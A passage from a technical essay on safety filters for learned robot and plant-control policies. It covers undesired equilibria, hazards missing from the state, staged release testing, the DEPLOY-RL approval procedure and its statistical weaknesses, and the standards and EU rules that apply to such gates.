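| CPO | 25.7% | 22.9 | 57.8% | 18.2 |
| EVO | 99.7% | 3.2 | 99.5% | 15.6 |
| Sauté | 57.5% | 17.5 | 99.8% | 14.3 |
| Simmer | 69.8% | 15.6 | 97.7% | 14.5 |
| SteinGate | 99.8% | 12.7 | 99.7% | 16.8 |

SteinGate met the limit about as often as EVO and had four times the return on the goal task. The paper's figures show higher returns than Sauté and Simmer only on the circle tasks, although the paper claims they were consistently higher. On the goal tasks, Sauté and Simmer both had higher returns than SteinGate in the runs that met the limit, but 14–44% of their runs did not meet it.

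These results show that overruns became rarer, but not whether they became milder. Because of step 2, a run with a cost of 26 and one with a cost of 2,000 both count as 1. The percentages in the table have the same limitation. A designer who cares about severity would have to keep the uncapped costs and examine the worst runs separately.

Small batches also limit what the test can detect. The researchers found that SteinGate kept costs under control with 8, 16 or 32 runs per update. But if one run in 1,000 is catastrophic, a batch of 32 has a 97% chance of containing none. The guarantee for each update holds with high probability, and only if the update changes the policy little enough for the chosen λ. This guarantee can't replace a run-time gate, which can block a catastrophic action before it happens.

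### Safe but stuck

A filtered plant can stay safe forever without finishing its task. Suppose a robot that can move in any direction across a floor has reached a round pillar, and its target is directly behind the pillar. The policy proposes moving straight towards the target. The filter removes all motion into the pillar, and since the proposed motion has no sideways component, the robot stops. This is an undesired equilibrium, meaning that the filtered plant stays at rest in a state other than the goal.

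Whether a small push would free the robot depends on the policy. Let the policy's forward speed be k₁ times the distance still to cover and its sideways speed k₂ times the distance from the original straight line. If a push moves the robot a small angle θ around the pillar, the filter leaves it with a speed along the surface of about

(4k₁ − k₂)θ

With k₁ = k₂, this is positive, so the robot continues around the pillar and reaches the target. If k₂ is more than four times k₁, the equilibrium is stable, so the robot returns to where it was stuck and can end up there from a region of starting points. Without the pillar, both policies would reach the target.

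A filtered plant can also enter a limit cycle, in which it repeats the same motion forever, or move further and further from its goal. The value of h stays at or above zero in every case, so monitoring it does not reveal the problem.

In April 2026, Chen and colleagues published a way to remove some of these equilibria by adjusting the controller and the filter together. Their method covers plants with linear equations and a linear controller:

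1. Simulate the filtered plant from 512 random starting points.
2. Score each run by its squared distance from the target at the end, plus a tenth of the squared distance accumulated along the way.
3. Adjust the controller's gains, the filter's weights for different directions, and γ to lower the average score.
4. Restrict each adjustment so that the controller would still reach the target if there were no filter.

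They tested it with a simulated point that moves at whatever velocity the controller chooses.

| Setting | Undesired equilibria before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a disk | Two, one of them stable | None observed |
| One round obstacle | One, stable | One, apparently unstable |
| Five elliptical obstacles in a box | Three stable and one unstable | Only unstable ones |

After the adjustment, the point reached the target from every sampled starting position. With an obstacle in the plane, at least one unstable equilibrium has to remain, because some paths pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right, and a robot exactly on the dividing line goes neither way. This is usually harmless in practice, since any small disturbance moves the robot off the equilibrium.

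Chen and colleagues prove that the controller stays stable without the filter, but they show only in simulation that the method removes the stable equilibria. They leave nonlinear plants and controllers to future work, so the method does not yet cover neural network policies.

Learned policies can also fail because the filter moves the robot into unfamiliar states. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm on recorded human demonstrations of three tasks, then added a moving object to the simulated table. The unfiltered policy completed 91% of its runs on average but was not safe. With a barrier filter, which pushed the arm off its path, it completed 4%.

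Their alternative slows or stops the arm along the path the policy has already chosen. The policy observes camera images and joint angles but not speed, so its inputs stay similar to those in training when the arm slows. With this filter, the policy completed 69% of runs when the arm had to be at rest during any contact, and 72% when gentle contact was allowed. Slowing down can't help if something permanently blocks the path, so such a gate still needs a check on progress, such as a time limit after which it requests a new plan or calls an operator.

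### Hazards missing from the state

Suppose a robot arm carries an open cup of hot coffee and tilts it above someone's lap. The arm and the cup stay 30 cm from everything, so a barrier function h based on distance stays positive while the coffee burns the person. For h to reflect this danger, the state must also include the cup's tilt, its contents and what lies beneath it. If the state omits the contents, no formula for h can distinguish a full cup from an empty one, so the gate must either forbid tilting both or allow it for both.

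Better geometry does not solve this. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes a barrier that is computed from live sensor data, covers a robot's whole body, and treats any object in its grip as part of the arm. On a set of simulated tasks, the barrier raised the share of collisions avoided from 23.1% to 91.2%, but it would still let the tilted cup pass because no collision occurs.

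Other tasks require contact with a person. Römer and colleagues, for example, had a real robot put a fork with food into a person's mouth. Their gate can allow contact if the arm's kinetic energy is below a limit. That limit can depend on the part of the body, whether the arm could clamp the person, and whether the surface touching them is sharp or blunt, so the gate may allow a spoon but not a knife at the same distance and speed.

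A latent safety filter can learn a hazard from labelled images when no one can write it as a formula. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes the usual design. An encoder compresses the camera image into a short list of numbers, the latent state. Another network predicts how each action would change the latent state, and a classifier flags latent states that are failures. The gate then learns a Hamilton-Jacobi value or tests a backup plan in the latent space.

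The paper points out that this design assumes the latent state contains everything the constraint depends on. The assumption can fail because many encoders learn to keep what is useful for the task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. For example, if pouring coffee earns the same reward wherever the coffee lands, the encoder may not learn to keep the position of a person's lap.

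*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures the effect by dividing the latent space into cells. In its test, a block visible only in camera images stands in a ball's way. With an encoder trained for planning, almost every safe move shared a cell with a hazardous one, so a filter could not tell them apart. With an encoder trained to keep safety information, fewer than half of the safe moves did. When the researchers calibrated the filters to miss the same share of hazards, the one with the safety encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the other, though at a miss rate of 20% the two performed equally.

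Other filters let the user specify the hazard during operation. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user supplies an image of the failure to avoid, and the filter rejects latent states whose similarity to that image exceeds a calibrated threshold. *From Words to Safety* (2025) uses a fixed set of templates to convert spoken or written instructions into constraints, locates the objects mentioned in the instructions in three dimensions, and enforces the constraints with a filter. Templates make the result easier to check, but an instruction that fits none of them cannot become a constraint.

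*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) shows that such filters are still unreliable. The user names one object as an obstacle, while touching another is harmless. In a grasping task, the arm touched the harmless object in 74% of cases and the named obstacle in 26%. In a wiping task, the figures were 56% and 38%. The filter responded to the instruction, but the arm still touched the named obstacle too often for the hazard to be under control. In a block-stacking task, the filter's own safety controller sometimes moved the arm out of the camera's view, so the value network could no longer assess the arm's full position.

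Engineers should therefore use such a filter in addition to a geometric gate and physical limits, such as a lid on the cup. They also have to identify the hazards first, because a user who doesn't think of the coffee won't mention it to the robot.

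## Deciding whether a trained policy may go live

A run-time gate cannot detect a hazard that is missing from its state, or two sensors that drift together. People have to look for such problems before release and examine the policy, the gate and the fallback controller as one system.

### The evidence, in order

A sensible testing sequence starts with the stages that put nobody at risk, because each stage can reveal faults that would make the next one dangerous.

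The first stage is to check the certificate's assumptions on the real machine. For the cart, this means measuring its braking with worn brakes and a full load, the delay between a command and its effect, and its sensor errors. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing such assumptions into a contract for each component. A component should report an "unknown" or degraded status when an assumption no longer holds.

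The team next runs stress tests in simulation, varying noise, delay, load and wear. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, recommends testing rare but severe events more often than they occur in reality. The team must correct for this when it estimates the real failure rate. For example, if storms make up 30% of the tests but 1% of operation, and the system fails in a tenth of the storm tests, those failures add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. Repeating the tests with the gate switched off shows how much the system depends on it.

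In the third stage, engineers inject faults into the gate and the fallback controller. They write down what should happen, then freeze a sensor, delay a message, crash the policy's computer or weaken a brake. Suppose the cart's distance sensor freezes at 4 m while the cart is moving at 3 m/s, and the policy keeps proposing full acceleration. With γ = 1, the gate first makes the cart brake, but as the speed falls, the calculated h rises. The gate then lets the cart cruise at about 2.5 m/s until it hits the wall. This test would show that the gate also has to check whether its readings are still changing.

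The policy's software can fail too. Nesti and colleagues run the network in one virtual machine and the monitor, fallback, sensors and actuators in another, so a crash or cyberattack in the first should not disable the second. Fault injection can test whether this separation works.

The fourth stage is shadow running. The policy and the gate receive live data from the plant and compute their outputs, but the existing controller stays in charge. Engineers can see late outputs, unfamiliar inputs and proposals that the gate would have blocked, but not the consequences of the policy's own actions. For example, if the existing controller never drives the cart faster than 1 m/s, shadow running never covers the states that the policy would have reached by accelerating. Engineers can partly fill this gap with simulations that start from recorded states and put the policy in control.

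In the last stage, the policy controls the plant with limited authority, which the team extends in steps, as at the Fadhili gas plant. The team might limit the cart to 1 m/s at first, then 2 and then 3. Safe driving at 1 m/s is little evidence that the cart is safe at 3 m/s, so the team needs new evidence at each step. The team should also decide in advance what would make it go back a step. Suppose the simulations predicted one gate intervention per 100 hours, but the plant has five in the first 100. If the prediction were right, the chance of five or more would be only 0.4%, so the simulator is probably wrong.

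*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains the policy on recorded data, then cautiously tunes only a limited set of parameters during deployment.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose each trial fails with probability p. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%:

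(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The table gives exact values, rounded.

| Trials, all successful | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The delivery robot's three successful runs on an urban route therefore don't rule out failure in more than half of all runs. To support a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, a machine would have to run for three million hours, or about 340 years, without a dangerous failure. A hundred machines running at the same time would take nearly three and a half years, and a single failure would increase the required hours by more than half.

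The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real operation and that the system does not change. A million simulated runs with braking at 2 m/s² provide no evidence about a track where the brakes deliver 1.5 m/s². Retraining changes the system, so *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) looks for policy updates that provably preserve safety on earlier tasks.

A gate can reduce the operating hours needed to show that a policy is safe enough to go live. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous action at most once per 100 hours, and the gate misses at most one such proposal in 10,000. If these failures are independent, multiplying the two rates gives harm at most once per million hours. Supporting the first figure takes 300 hours without a dangerous proposal. Supporting the second takes 30,000 injected dangerous proposals, all blocked by the gate, which software can generate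 quickly. The failures would not be independent if, for example, a frozen sensor could both cause the dangerous proposal and make the gate accept it.

### How DEPLOY-RL reaches a decision

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, propose a statistical procedure for the release decision. It begins with a deployment contract, which specifies four things:

- the mix of operating conditions, in their tests 70% normal and 30% stressful
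- the largest share of these conditions in which the policy may fail, ε = 5%
- the statistical error level, α = 10%
- the conventional controller that runs if the policy is not approved

Each simulated run under conditions x, such as a given sensor noise and delay, receives a score:

f(x) = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time)

Tail risk is an average over the worst 5% of outcomes, and recovery time is measured as a fraction of the run's length. A run fails if it scores below 0.8.

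The procedure then searches for the boundary between passing and failing conditions. A Gaussian process, fitted to the runs so far, predicts the score μ and its uncertainty σ for conditions not yet tried. The next run uses the conditions with the highest value of

−|μ − 0.8| + 2σ + γw

The first term favours conditions near the boundary, and the second favours those with uncertain scores. In the third, w measures how common the conditions are under the contract, and the weight γ rises from 0.5 towards 2 during the search. The search does fewer runs in conditions that the plant will rarely meet, because a boundary there has little effect on the decision.

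A neural network called the certifier turns a summary of the search into a predicted risk, p̂. Calibration corrects for its errors, much as it does for the learned run-time measures described earlier, but here each data point is a whole policy:

1. Take 500 policies that the certifier has not seen in training.
2. Test each one in fresh conditions drawn from the contract, and label it unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of them.
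3. Give each safe policy an error of 0 and each unsafe policy an error of 1 − p̂.
4. Sort the errors and let q be the 451st smallest, which is the rank that the 10% error level requires.

The fresh conditions matter because the search deliberately seeks out difficult ones, which would distort the labels. The decision for a new policy is then:

- **Deploy** if p̂ + q is at most 5%.
- **Reject** if p̂ is above 5%.
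- **Abstain** otherwise, and run the conventional controller.

If q is 2%, for example, the procedure approves a policy with p̂ = 1%, abstains at 4% and rejects at 8%.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of a paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process. The table gives averages over both plants. False go is the share of approved policies that turn out to be unsafe, and coverage is the share of all policies that receive a definite decision.

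| Method | False go | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| Approval by an ensemble of networks | 8.6% | 79.8% |
| Standard learned policy, no approval step | 29.4% | 97.2% |
| Robust model predictive control | 11.2% | 71.4% |
| Chance-constrained model predictive control | 14.6% | 82.3% |
| Ordinary model predictive control | 18.7% | 93.2% |
| PID, a basic feedback controller | 22.3% | 94.1% |

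Without the option to abstain, DEPLOY-RL's false-go rate rose to 16.4%.

### What those figures mean

The overall rate of 4.4% is the average of 3.7% for the paper mill and 5.1% for Tennessee Eastman, the harder plant, so the claim of less than 5% holds on average but not for Tennessee Eastman. Coverage counts rejections as well as approvals, and a procedure that rejected every policy would have 100% coverage, so the reported 88.6% does not mean that the method approved most policies.

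The size of the improvement also depends on which method is used for comparison. Jang and colleagues claim to halve the number of simulations, using 152 runs where other approval methods need 280 to 320. But an established boundary-search method needed only 185. That method had a false-go rate of 7.2%, compared with 4.8% for DEPLOY-RL, when coverage was adjusted to 85% for both. The 152 runs also exclude calibration. Labelling 500 policies with 500 runs each, the number Jang and colleagues consider sufficient, takes 250,000 runs.

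A policy can pass with frequent violations. A violation rate of 0.40 gives a score of exactly 0.8 if the other two terms are zero. This is very unlikely, because a policy that violates its limits 40% of the time should also have a poor worst 5%, and the plant would have to recover from every violation immediately. A less extreme case is plausible if the violations are small. In the paper mill, if the paper's moisture is outside its limits for 144 minutes of a 480-minute run, the tail risk is 0.1 because the moisture is only slightly outside, and recovery takes 24 minutes, the score is 1 − (0.15 + 0.03 + 0.01) = 0.81, which passes.

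That may be acceptable for a quality limit, since slightly damp paper can be recycled. But a single violation of a limit that protects people, such as a pressure limit, should fail the run whatever the other terms are.

The pass mark for a whole policy is also lenient for dangerous plants. A policy counts as safe if it fails in no more than 5% of the contract's conditions. With three eight-hour runs a day, this allows about one failed run a week. Stressful conditions make up 30% of the mix, so a policy that never fails in normal conditions can fail in one stressful run in six and still count as safe.

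The theorem limits the chance that a policy is both approved and unsafe to at most 10%, but the table reports a different quantity. Suppose a company submits 1,000 policies and the procedure approves 100, of which 60 are unsafe. Only 6% of all the policies are both approved and unsafe, which satisfies the theorem, but 60% of the approved ones are unsafe. An operator who has just received an approval needs to know the 60% figure, which the theorem does not limit. If fewer than 10% of all policies were unsafe, even approving every one would satisfy the theorem.

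A further difficulty with calibration is that the decision rule compares p̂ with a 5% failure rate, whereas the calibration error compares it with a yes-or-no label. Suppose 100 of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe, each failing in 20% of conditions, and the certifier correctly gives each a p̂ of 0.2. Each of their errors is then 0.8, so q is 0.8 and the procedure can never approve a policy. The rule is useful in such a case only if p̂ is close to 1 for nearly every unsafe policy, as it would be if the certifier estimated the chance that a policy is unsafe. The mistake is on the cautious side, but an engineer who copies the method should train the certifier to estimate that chance.

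The theorem also requires the new policy to come from the same source as the calibration policies. In the tests, these came from 18 training configurations, each repeated with about 28 random seeds. In practice, a team usually trains many policies and submits the one that looks best, or revises a rejected policy and tries again. If an unsafe policy has a 5% chance of approval each time, 20 independent attempts give a 64% chance of at least one approval.

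An assessor with a single policy can use a simpler test that does not depend on where the policy came from. If the finished policy fails in at most 16 of 500 fresh runs drawn from the contract, the assessor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 5%. The test needs more runs than the boundary search but no calibration policies. *SPoRt* (2025) instead bounds the probability that a particular new policy violates a safety property.

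All of these guarantees depend on the simulator and the assumed conditions. When actual conditions differed from the contract by 10%, DEPLOY-RL's false-go rate rose to 7.2%, and at 30% it reached 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced the rate at 30% to 9.2%, still about twice the original rate. Jang and colleagues therefore recommend checking the simulator against the plant, recalibrating, and running the policy in shadow mode. They did not test the method on a real plant.

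Abstaining does not make the plant safe either. The fallback in these tests was robust model predictive control with tightened limits. The ordinary version of that controller has a false-go rate of 11.2% in the table, and the other conventional controllers have rates of up to 22.3%. Running a conventional controller may still be the right choice, because operators know its weaknesses and can repair it, but it has to pass the same tests as the learned policy.

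### What standards and law require

Most of the relevant standards cover the parts of a system that ensure safety and do not set a pass mark for a learned policy. A conventional gate around a learned policy is therefore easier to certify than a learned gate.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, which offers guidance rather than requirements, sorts AI components into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I components under existing functional safety standards. Class II components need additional methods, and for class III no sufficient methods are known. Deep neural networks usually belong to class II or III. The report also grades how a system uses AI. A learned gate that makes safety decisions automatically is at the most demanding level, A1. A learned policy behind a conventional gate probably fits level C, because it is outside the safety function but affects how often that function has to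 act. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes barrier functions as one way to supervise such a policy. It warns that simple limits on the output can leave the learned component doing little more than following the limiter.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, is under revision. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, but the 2010 edition is still the published one (IEC, 2026). BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a draft of the new edition, covers class I software, and class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to IEC, the revision also adds requirements for regression testing and, in the hardware part, for common-cause failures. The regression testing requirements would affect a learned gate after retraining, and the common-cause requirements are relevant to gates that share sensors with their fallback.

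TS 22440 is unfinished. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part as a project whose scope includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. A gate around a learned policy is such a function. In April 2026, ISO/IEC closed voting on a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples.

IEC 61511 (IEC, 2026) applies the same principles to emergency shutdown systems in process plants. A protective function inside the ordinary control system can count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk unless engineers build it to the standard's requirements for safety systems. This limit applies to a gate that runs on the process control computer.

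The first part of ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, and the second covers complete robot installations. The safety functions it specifies, such as protective stops and limits on speed or contact force, have to work regardless of which software plans the motion. For aircraft, ASTM F3269, revised in 2021, describes an architecture very close to a gate, in which a monitor and recovery functions keep a complex function within safe bounds. Developers then mainly have to prove that the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions work.

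The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) explains that an independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Such machinery must also stay within defined limits however its behaviour evolves, and the purpose of a gate is to enforce those limits.

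It is less clear whether a network that no longer learns after release counts as self-evolving. The law firm Gowling WLG takes the rule to cover any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* treats the word "self-evolving" as decisive and gives a continuously updating algorithm as an example. A manufacturer with a learned gate should therefore consult an assessment body early. A learned policy may fall outside the rule if a conventional gate alone ensures safety.

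An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has also removed machinery from the EU AI Act's direct rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add those requirements to the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). EUROGIP expects this to spare manufacturers a second conformity assessment. Social Europe's opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* gives the Commission's deadline as August 2028 and objects that workers will lack equivalent protection until then.

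### Questions for an assessor

1. Does the certificate cover recoverable states, or only states without a violation at this moment? A car can be too fast to stop in time before it has violated anything.
2. Who measured the delays and actuator limits on this particular machine? With one-step prediction, the delivery robot's gate worked in the model but failed on the real machine.
3. Can a single action satisfy every constraint? The cart with a follower had two positive barriers and no acceptable action.
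4. If the safety measure is learned, how large are its errors near the boundary? A network with a small average error could still approve a cart that was certain to crash.
5. Does the gate check the combined effect of several actions? In the Tennessee Eastman test, a series of individually approved changes emptied a vessel.
6. How does the fallback perform alone, from the states in which it will take over? The model racing car's backup controller usually collided when it drove alone in simulation.
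7. What happens if a sensor freezes or drifts? The drifting moisture sensor in the simulated timber kiln triggered no alarm.
8. Which hazards are missing from the state? A gate based on distance would let a robot pour hot coffee into someone's lap.
9. How much useful work does the gated system do? On a track with sharp corners, the delivery robot's learned policy was no faster behind its gate than the fallback alone.
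10. What happens if the gate is switched off? A policy trained behind a filter may never have learned to avoid obstacles by itself.
11. Can a good result on one measure offset a violation on another? DEPLOY-RL's score can pass a paper mill that spends much of a run outside its moisture limits.
12. How many policies did the team train, and how often did it submit one for approval? With enough attempts, an unsafe policy is likely to pass.
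13. How will operators notice that conditions no longer match the tests? DEPLOY-RL's false-go rate rose sharply when conditions differed from the contract.
14. Which tests will the team repeat after retraining? The learned value that protected the four-legged robot described only one version of its policy.
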